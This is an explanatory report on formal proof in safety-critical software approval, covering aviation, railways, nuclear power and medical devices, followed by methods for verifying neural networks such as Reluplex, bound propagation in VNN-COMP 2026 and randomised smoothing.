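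A unit proof of MCAS would probably have succeeded. The false angle on the Lion Air flight was a plausible value, so an assumption about the sensor's range would not have excluded it, and the requirements specified the wrong output for it. The proof would have given Boeing stronger evidence that the code met those requirements, without showing that they were wrong.

One piece of MAX software did depart from its requirements. Every MAX was supposed to alert the pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing disclosed in 2019 that the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. A proof against the original requirement would have exposed this, though a unit proof might have missed it if the error was already in the low-level requirements the programmers worked from. Boeing's engineers found the discrepancy in 2017 without a proof, and the company put off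 correcting it. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because the alert could have helped mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

A proof about the whole aircraft, rather than the code, could have caught the main flaw. The US House committee that investigated the crashes noted that, under Boeing's own guidelines, MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". No tool can check whether something is objectionable. Engineers could instead have specified that no single false sensor reading may push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the control column, and a model checker that allowed for sensor faults and repeated activations would have found a counterexample. But anyone who thought to write that requirement could have seen the problem from the design, because only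 one sensor fed the system.

Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the requirements for MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. A proof could help to show that the code meets these new requirements.

Requiring proof for the most critical software would not necessarily have helped either. Such a rule would have to define "most critical" by software level, and the level comes from the hazard assessment. A "major" rating leads to level C, so on that rating alone, a rule requiring proof at level A would not have applied to MCAS.

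## How rail, nuclear and medical device approval treats proof

Aviation authorities accept proof but don't require it, and the main software standards for railways, nuclear plants and medical devices don't require it either. Some buyers and regulators have asked for it anyway. The Paris metro operator and New York's subway have commissioned proofs of train control systems. In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator would not let a power station start up until its owner had verified the shutdown software mathematically. The US medical device regulator has researched proof but has not required manufacturers to supply it.

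### Railways

European suppliers of signalling and train control software follow standards from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. For safety-related software, an assessor judges whether the supplier has met the standard.

The software's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, determines how much checking it needs. According to LDRA, a maker of testing tools, engineers set the level by deciding how often each hazard would be tolerable, working out how often the functions behind it may fail, and looking up the level for that rate. At SIL 4, dangerous failures of a function must occur less than once in 100 million hours. The level determines which techniques the developer should use, but, as with aircraft, nobody tests the software against the failure rate.

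EN 50128 set out those techniques from 2001. CENELEC published the successor, EN 50716, as *Railway Applications* (2023). The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing EN 50128. EN 50716 treats levels 1 and 2 alike, and levels 3 and 4 alike.

| Technique in EN 50716 | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of software components | Recommended | Highly recommended |
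| Static analysis of components | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Running tests on components | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Measuring how much code the tests exercise | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that configuration data are correct | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Not recommended | Not recommended |

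A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain in writing what replaces it. But the standard also lists combinations of techniques that the assessor has to accept. At SIL 3 and 4, a developer can combine testing and coverage measurement with either formal proof or static analysis, which in this standard includes design reviews. Formal proof is therefore optional, and a developer who uses it still has to test the code. Formal methods are also one of ten highly recommended techniques for modelling a design, and the developer must use at least one of the ten.

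EN 50716 has a "mandatory" grade but does not give it to formal methods, and RATP, the Paris operator, describes EN 50128 as highly recommending them. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger requirement, stating that EN 50128 made formal methods "mandatory" for the highest levels and that EN 50716 confirms this.

The standard discourages machine learning at every level from 1 to 4 but does not ban it. A supplier who wanted to use a neural network, for example, would have to justify the choice in writing.

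### Paris Métro line 14

RATP turned to formal methods because it was worried about software that its supplier had already written. The software, SACEM, was RATP's first computerised train protection system. It had more than 60,000 lines of code and was due to enter service on the RER A suburban line. RATP had the code modelled in Z, a mathematical notation. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that the modelling revealed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the system entered service in 1989. This is strong evidence that formal work can make a system safer, although Bonvoisin, who ran RATP's reliability and safety division, does not estimate how many of these scenarios more testing would have revealed.

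The developers used proof from the start on line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. They used the B method, in which developers write a short mathematical model of what the system must guarantee, then add detail until the model is a program.

As a simplified example, suppose one train follows another. Let *r* be the position of the leading train's rear, in metres along the track, and let *L* be the furthest point the following train may reach. The safety property is *L* ≤ *r*. Every event in the model produces a proof obligation, a small theorem stating that if the property held before the event, it still holds afterwards. When the leading train moves forward by *d* metres, the theorem is that *L* ≤ *r* implies *L* ≤ *r* + *d*, which is true as long as *d* is not negative. If the train can roll backwards, *d* can be negative and the proof fails. The engineers then have to change the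 design, for example by keeping *L* at least 5 metres short of the furthest point the leading train's rear has reached and recording the assumption that no train rolls back more than 5 metres.

Engineers then refine the model by replacing it with a more detailed one and proving that the new version does only what the old one allowed. The first model might permit any *L* that respects the 5-metre margin. A later one calculates *L* from a position stored in whole metres. If this model rounds to the nearest metre, it stores 100.6 as 101 and sets *L* to 96. The margin allows only 95.6, so the proof fails. Rounding down sets *L* to 95, and the proof succeeds. After enough refinements, the model contains only instructions that a translator can convert into an ordinary programming language.

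The line 14 models ran to more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations, according to ter Beek and colleagues. The proof tool proved more than 90% of them automatically, and people guided it through another 8.1%, or about 2,250. A post on an engineering mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, puts this work at 7.1 person-months, or roughly 16 proofs per working day. It also puts the resulting program at 86,000 lines of Ada, though Bonvoisin gives 150,000. The developers did no unit testing of the safety-critical software and tested it only after integration and as part of the whole system. The software for a later project, a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, had 43,610 proof obligations, and only 3.3% of them needed human guidance.

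The results seem to have been excellent. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that no bugs were found after the proofs, either in later testing or in service. RATP's Claude Hennebert was slightly more cautious in 1998, calling the software "almost perfect the first time", a remark reprinted in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). CLEARSY sells the proof tool, and the report of no bugs is on the tool's own website, so an independent audit would carry more weight. Safety also depends on the processor running the software, which attaches a check code to each value so that it can detect hardware errors and stop the train.

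### Operators that asked for proof

RATP goes further than French regulations require. According to Bonvoisin, the rules introduced in 2002 require a transparent safety demonstration, a comparison with a reference system and an independent assessor. RATP decided to promote formal methods "as far as possible", including in its calls for tender. Since 2010 it has also run its own proofs on suppliers' software, whatever methods the suppliers used.

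Model checking worked better than B for RATP's interlockings, the systems that lock points and signals so that two trains cannot take conflicting routes. RATP tried B on them but concluded that B was too far from the skills of signalling engineers, and none of its suppliers used it for interlockings.

New York City Transit asked for a system-level proof when it bought a new train control system for the Flushing line. CLEARSY's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* describes the company's work from 2011 to 2013 to prove that trains could not collide, derail on an unlocked switch or exceed the speed limit. These properties depend on the trains, the trackside computers, the radio link and the existing signals, so no proof about a single program could establish them.

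The theorem was that the three properties follow from a list of assumptions. To find those assumptions, CLEARSY's engineers had to consider how old a radio message could be, what happened when a wheel slipped, and whether a manually driven train might pass a signal. They agreed the list with the transit agency and the supplier, Thales, then wrote it in plain language so that engineers could check it again before the line opened and after any change. The proof was only one part of the safety assessment.

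A proof that a specification ensures safety can catch the sort of error that brought down the two 737 MAX aircraft, whose software met a flawed requirement. Ter Beek and colleagues describe the same gap between specification and safety in Urbalis 400, a train control product that Alstom developed with the B formal method. The proofs showed that the software met its specification but not that meeting it would keep trains apart. Proving that took a separate model relating the trains' actual positions to the positions the software calculated.

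Demand for such proofs has continued. Battelle, the project's independent safety assessor, was the customer for the proof on New York's Culver line, according to CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020). CLEARSY could reuse much of the Flushing model because it did not depend on the details of one supplier's software. RATP commissioned a similar proof for Octys, a system designed to let different suppliers' equipment work together. Experts had justified some of Octys's safety rules without documenting their reasons, because the suppliers wanted to protect trade secrets. RATP worried that a future supplier would misinterpret those rules.

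### Nuclear power

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant must convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that the plant's safety systems are adequate. IEC 60880 is the international standard for the most critical software, such as the program that shuts down a reactor. It covers development from requirements to maintenance but does not require formal proof. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), does not require compliance with such standards, but advises that compliance greatly helps the operator's case.

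ONR expects that case to rest on two "legs". One is production excellence, which means evidence that the supplier specified, built and tested the system well. The other is independent confidence-building, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods and tools. If they find a significant number of faults, the operator must fix them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

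For the highest class of system, ONR expects rigorous analysis of the source code. It also expects the machine code to be translated back into a form that can be compared with the specification, to catch any error introduced by the compiler or anything else. The guide gives mathematical proof of equivalence as an example of how to do this. For microprocessors, the operator can present either a long service record free of design faults or a formal proof of the design backed by testing. ONR's tests for robustness include checking for "cliff edge effects", where a system becomes unsafe when conditions go slightly beyond the specified limits.

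ONR also limits the reliability an operator may claim for a system. With current techniques, the best claim it will accept for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands. To support that figure with 99% confidence, a tester needs about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. The same calculation led to billions of hours for aircraft, but running 46,000 simulated demands is practical. A shutdown system that acts once a year and fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about once in 10,000 years. Where the most important functions need more than one safety system and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

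Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that began generating in 1995, helped shape this approach. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. The owner, Nuclear Electric, commissioned an independent analysis using MALPAS, a tool that works out mathematically what each part of a program computes so that analysts can compare the result with the specification. Nuclear Electric's engineers also used MALPAS to show that the machine code in the memory chips matched the source code, so they did not have to trust the compiler. The regulator licensed the plant, which also has a second protection system that does not use software.

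### Darlington

A regulator came closest to requiring proof at Darlington, a nuclear power station east of Toronto. Each of its four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects liquid poison into the moderator, the fluid that slows the neutrons (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). These were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to use software for decision-making, and the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no experience judging such software.

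By 1987 the board had lost confidence in the programs. The owner, Ontario Hydro, had tested them extensively, but many design documents did not exist, and an earlier analysis had not satisfied the board. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the board insisted on formal verification. Ontario Hydro agreed "reluctantly", according to *Parnas Tables*, an account by Kelly, an engineer who worked on the project.

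*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how three teams divided the work. One team wrote tables that specified precisely what the system should do. Another worked from the code and wrote tables of what each part did. A third compared the two sets.

A simple table might specify three cases for a sensor reading. The software shuts down the reactor if the reading is at or above a limit, keeps its previous decision if the reading is less than two units below the limit, and does not shut down the reactor if the reading is any lower. An analyst can check that these cases cover every possible reading and never overlap. If the code shuts down the reactor only when the reading is above the limit, a table of the code's behavior will differ from the specified one when the reading equals the limit, and the analysts have to decide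 whether the difference matters.

The programs contained 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal, and the teams did nearly all of this work by hand. One sample with 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables. The full set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly and many colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

Kelly estimates the cost at about 18 million dollars in one passage and more than 30 million in another. The lower figure equalled about ten days' interest on the money borrowed to build the station, so Ontario Hydro could justify the expense as long as the work did not delay the licence. Kelly thinks the work brought "no increase in safety" and ignored real concerns such as the compiler and the timing of the program.

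The verification secured a conditional licence in 1990. Ontario Hydro could not change the software, because the board doubted that anyone could assess a change without repeating the whole verification. The company also had to redesign the software within a few years to make it easier to maintain. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* confirms that the regulators considered the original software safe to use.

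For the redesign, Ontario Hydro planned the verification before writing the code. Engineers used software tools to help check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. They also proved properties for ranges of constants, so they could adjust a value within its range without a new proof. The rod system had 84 inputs and 27 outputs, according to Lawford and Wassyng. The regulator reviewed a "slice" of the finished work, from requirements to code, and the developers could not know beforehand which slice it would choose.

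The Darlington case suggests that a regulator may demand proof when it faces an unfamiliar technology and has no agreed way to judge it. Regulators of autonomous vehicles are in a similar position. But Darlington's programs were small and followed written rules, and verifying them still took a large team about a year.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. For most of these, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, which usually includes clinical trials. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies review all but the lowest-risk devices.

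The main software standard for medical devices, IEC 62304, dates from 2006 and had a major amendment in 2015. It puts software in class C if a failure could contribute to death or serious injury, class B if the worst result is a less serious injury, and class A if the software cannot create an unacceptable risk. Protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the dose a pump can deliver, may lower the class. Developers must write and test requirements in every class. Class B adds a software architecture and checks on individual units, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

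When developers choose the class, they must assume that the software will fail. This avoids having to measure very small failure rates, but it also means that a pump program with a complete proof goes into the same class as one without.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, does not require proof and lets developers choose how to verify their software. The FDA recognises the standard but does not require manufacturers to use it. In its 2023 guidance on software in applications for approval, the agency asks for a risk assessment, requirements, a description of the architecture and test results, but not for proof. In its 2002 guidance on software validation, it acknowledges that developers can test every input only in the simplest programs, and recommends careful engineering and reviews throughout development.

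Medical companies had tried formal methods by 1993. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) included a Hewlett-Packard medical instrument among its 12 case studies, alongside the SACEM train control system and the Darlington nuclear shutdown system.

The FDA became interested in proof in the 2000s because of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 adverse event reports about these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Software defects were one of the main problems. In 2010 the agency offered to analyse manufacturers' code before they applied for approval.

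FDA scientists also worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a model of a generic pump that lets patients give themselves extra doses of pain relief. In a study published in 2011, the team converted the model into a network of states and clocks and used a model checker to prove safety properties, such as that a patient cannot get an extra dose while certain alarms are active. The researchers then generated code from the model and tested it on a real pump. They could check only some of the safety requirements this way, since others depended on the hardware or were too vague to express mathematically.

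The project showed that proof was feasible for a pump's control software, but the FDA did not require it. Its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case.

The FDA has been far more permissive about AI than the railway standard. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of which help doctors interpret medical images. The evidence for these devices is largely statistical, such as how often a program finds a tumour in scans it was not trained on.

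Updates pose the same difficulty for medical devices as for cars. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

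A company whose program looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner. The company could commit to releasing the new version only if, on a set of test scans, it finds at least as many strokes as the old one with no more false alarms. The FDA does not ask for a proof in its guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, but a car regulator could use the same arrangement and make a proof one of the conditions for release.

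### Why a reactor or metro line is easier to prove safe than a car

| | Railways | Nuclear power | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the software | Independent assessor, with the operator often doing its own checks | National nuclear regulator | FDA in the US, notified bodies in the EU |
| Main evidence expected | Tests, reviews and an independent assessment | Evidence of good production, plus independent checks | Risk assessment, requirements and test results |
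| Position of proof | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but replaceable | Accepted; demanded at Darlington | Accepted, not required |
| What proof achieved | About 20 unsafe scenarios found in SACEM; no reported bugs in line 14's proved software | A conditional licence for Darlington | A research pump with some proved properties |

The successful proofs in this table concern systems with few inputs, each with a clear meaning. Darlington's rod system had 84 inputs, and an engineer could specify the correct decision for every combination. A car's camera produces millions of pixel values many times a second, so an engineer can't write that kind of specification for it.

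Trains and reactors also have a simple response to contradictory data, which is to stop the train or shut down the reactor. This may be expensive, but it is rarely dangerous, so engineers can prove that the software does it whenever the data conflict. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a drone cannot stop flying without coming down somewhere. Stopping an infusion pump can also be dangerous, because some patients would die without the drug.

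A metro operator controls much of the environment as well. It knows where the track goes, which trains are on it and how quickly they can brake, and on a driverless line it can put doors between the platform and the track. These facts become the assumptions of a proof. On New York's lines, trains without the new equipment share the tracks, which makes a proof harder, but it can still include them because they run on rails and the signalling system can detect them. A proof about a car would need assumptions about cyclists, drunk drivers and badly parked lorries. Assumptions cautious enough to always be true may leave the car unable to move, while more optimistic ones will sometimes be false.

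Stability matters because a proof applies to one version of the software. Ontario Hydro could not change its first shutdown programs, and a metro system may keep the same basic design for decades. Developers of self-driving cars often release new software several times a year, and retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in ways that nobody specified. Automated tools make a proof much easier to repeat, but only where a specification exists.

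Rail operators also have the expertise and the motive to ask for proof. RATP employs engineers who can evaluate a proof, buys a small number of systems, and uses each one for many years. A car buyer has no such engineers and cannot ask the manufacturer for proof. A robotaxi company could insist on proof from its suppliers, as RATP does, but many write their own driving software, so the demand would have to come from a regulator, an insurer or a city.

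## What can be proved about a neural network

Because nobody can specify every picture that contains a stop sign, researchers prove narrower properties of neural networks. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's decision.

Let *x* be the input, such as a photo of a stop sign, and let *C*(*x*) be the network's decision. The network is locally robust at *x* with radius ε if

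*C*(*x*′) = *C*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between two inputs, often measured as the largest change in any single number. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each value can rise or fall by up to two steps, independently of the others. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so it has up to 5³⁰⁷² such variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

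Local robustness can be proved without defining a stop sign, because the proof only has to show that small changes to an image do not change the network's decision. However, a network that always mistakes the sign for an advert is also robust. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a network is both correct and provably robust.

When a network's inputs have clear meanings, engineers can prove that it follows a rule across a whole region of inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked networks that tell a drone how to avoid other aircraft. One rule is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" in a fast head-on encounter where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3 degrees of straight ahead. The rule doesn't depend on any sampled input, but to write it, somebody has to know which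 advice is wrong throughout the region.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU calculates a weighted sum, *z*, of its inputs. It outputs *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, *z*).

Suppose a delivery robot uses two ReLUs to decide how much to slow down when it drifts from the middle of its path. The input *x* is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the output *y* is the reduction in speed in metres per second. The structure comes from an example in *Reluplex*:

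- *a* = max(0, *x*)
- *b* = max(0, −*x*)
- *y* = *a* + *b*

The specification requires that *y* never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method is to calculate an interval for each quantity in turn. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether *y* can exceed 1.5. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats *a* and *b* as independent, as if the robot could drift left and right at once.

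Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *a* is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A linear relaxation gives the same result without a split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, *x*) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so *a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2. Likewise, *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels the *x* terms and gives *y* ≤ 1. Unlike the intervals, the straight lines preserve the fact that *b* falls as *a* rises.

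In this example, the relaxation happens to give the exact maximum. In a larger network, the straight lines are only approximations whose errors build up from layer to layer, so practical tools combine relaxation with splitting.

### Exact solvers and the collision-avoidance networks

An exact solver always reaches the right answer given enough time. The crudest version splits every ReLU into its two cases, which produces about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations for a network with 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

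Reluplex is often much faster than the crude version because it splits ReLUs into cases as rarely as possible. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, using an extended form of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the ReLU only after five repairs. It also tightens the bounds on the neurons' values, and after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. The search ends with either a counterexample or, if every case leads to a contradiction, a proof.

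The team tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning advice. The developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, could replace the table and use less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

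Reluplex proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours altogether. A second rule limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking more than two and a half hours for each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. After 11 hours, the solver also found a fault in one network, whose advice for a particular input conflicted with the table. Simulations had already shown the same kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

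Another rule failed on 35 networks, but the team judged their behaviour acceptable. The rule had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore reveal a mistake in either the specification or the network.

The team also proved local robustness around a few inputs, but the time needed rose steeply with the radius. At one input, the proof took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1.

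### Bound propagation and the 2026 competition

The leading tools now calculate linear bounds layer by layer, usually on graphics processors, and split a case only when its bounds are inconclusive. Each split creates two smaller problems with tighter bounds, and the tool drops any problem whose bounds prove the property. With unlimited time, splitting would give an exact answer for a ReLU network. When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so the tool can also search for the slopes that give the tightest final result.

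Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

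The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
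|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photos, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photos, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photos, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
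| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since 2017, partly because of faster hardware. Three tools solved all 186 problems, and one of them, PyRAT, proved the rule about distant, slower aircraft for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the table, which has 138 million parameters, but some of these properties let only a single pixel change. Vision transformers, which have a more complicated design, were much harder despite being about 2,000 times smaller. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs caution because the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong, and the transformer set contains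 few, if any, false properties that would expose an unsound tool.

The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for cars. The networks classified up to 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the robustness properties, even those that allowed each pixel value to change by only one step. For most of the properties, the winning tool found an altered image that changed the network's decision. Results were far better for a simplified object detector, for which the winning tool proved 66 of 72 properties. Each of these requires at least one of the detector's boxes to still identify the object after small pixel changes. The detector's developers had trained it on deliberately altered images, which probably helped.

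Training a network to be provably robust can reduce its accuracy. One network trained this way on small photos in ten categories classified 83.5% of test images correctly and was provably robust to changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 on 66.0%. The figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5% for a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, and both networks' error rates would be far too high for a car.

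The competition's percentages don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images, because the proposers of several problem sets removed images that a basic method could already handle, to make the competition harder. Some sets come from industry. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and seven tools solved all 62 of those problems. Collins also studied this application with EASA in a project called ForMuLA.

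### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it does not analyse the network's internal structure. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common decision. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how robust that decision is. The theorem does not cover the original network, which may still be fragile.

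Suppose there are two possible decisions, and the network chooses "stop sign" for a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. The majority decision then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than the certified radius

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a fraction *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. Distance now means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With more than two possible decisions, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fractions for the most common decision and the runner-up.

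The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced the fraction *p*. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst network, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the two decisions, with all the "not a stop sign" decisions on the side the cloud moves towards. A change of size *d* then reduces the fraction of "stop sign" decisions to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*. For every other network with the same *p*, the fraction after the change is at least as high.

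Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a real network, so the system has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign". The calculation used for failure-free test miles then gives 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.993, which means a radius of about 1.23. Using 100,000 copies would increase the radius only to about 1.9.

The guarantee therefore combines a theorem with a statistical estimate, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being unjustified. For a camera that takes ten images a second, this could mean as many as 36 unjustified certificates an hour on average. Lowering the permitted chance to one in a billion reduces the radius fairly little, to about 1.02 when all 1,000 copies agree. The bigger difficulty for a moving vehicle is running the network 1,000 times on every image.

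In 2019 one of the team's smoothed classifiers was correct on 67% of photos in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, and both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. Even a radius of 1 is small, equivalent to changing one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or shifting 1,000 values by 8 steps each out of 255.

### Inputs that nobody has sampled

A vehicle will encounter images that were not in any test set, and a proof of local robustness around a test image does not cover them. In the University of York guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that it is unclear what assurance, if any, such proofs provide. They add that the choice of radius around the test image is arbitrary.

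Proofs about individual test images can support a statistical estimate for new ones. If a network is correct and provably robust on 66% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, the same will be true of about 66% of new images from the same source, give or take one percentage point. This estimate is useful, but it applies to typical images, and a different city or season may count as a different source.

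Another approach is to prove a property of all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues did this by using two copies of a network to check whether any two inputs that are close together can produce very different scores. The property has to concern scores rather than decisions, because any network that can make more than one decision will make different decisions for some inputs that are close together. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the team could complete such proofs only for small networks.

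A third option is to do the proof while the vehicle is moving. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose a monitor that checks only the region the system could enter next and triggers a fallback if the check fails. This can save a lot of computation, because a grid that needs 100 points to cover a path needs a trillion to cover a six-dimensional space at the same spacing. The method still needs a safety condition that engineers can express mathematically. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on a satellite docking problem, whose inputs are physical quantities rather than images.

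### Fog, fallen signs and pedestrians

Fog changes nearly every pixel. An ImageNet photo of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a faint haze that brightened each by 8 steps out of 255 would change the photo by about 12 on the scale used for smoothing, far outside a radius of 1. A sign lying on its side differs even more from the original picture. Increasing the radius to include such images would not help, because the larger radius would also include pictures of other things.

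Researchers have responded by describing realistic changes with a few numbers and proving robustness over the range of those numbers. VNN-COMP includes several examples. In one, a network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the best tools proved 64 of the 72 properties and disproved the other eight. In another, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved in 8 of 21 cases that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, and found counterexamples in 12. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that real roads look like them.

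A third example involves a camera moving indoors. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. Camera movement is the right kind of change to address, but the movements covered, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, were far too small for a vehicle.

A deeper problem is that "pedestrian" has no mathematical specification. Khlaaf and Ryan consider the specifications of perception systems unsuitable for this kind of proof. Perception contracts, like the one Li and colleagues wrote for aircraft landings, avoid the problem but depend on sampling.

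Collision avoidance is easier because the original table defines the correct advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses two simplified, open-source systems of this kind. The developers compare a network with every entry in the table and store the correct advice for each wrong answer in a small second table, which the system consults first. The networks in the best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system reproduces all of them. This guarantee covers only the points listed in the table, but an aircraft can be between them. An earlier version used formal verification to cover continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same height.

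### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Rounding errors in a verification tool's own calculations can invalidate its proofs. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues tracked the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that other researchers later exploited rounding in a solver to mislead a verification tool. Tools based on bounds can avoid this problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

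A correct proof may not apply to the computer in the vehicle, because most proofs assume the network runs in exact arithmetic. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Processors that do many calculations in parallel may change the order of operations from one run to the next.

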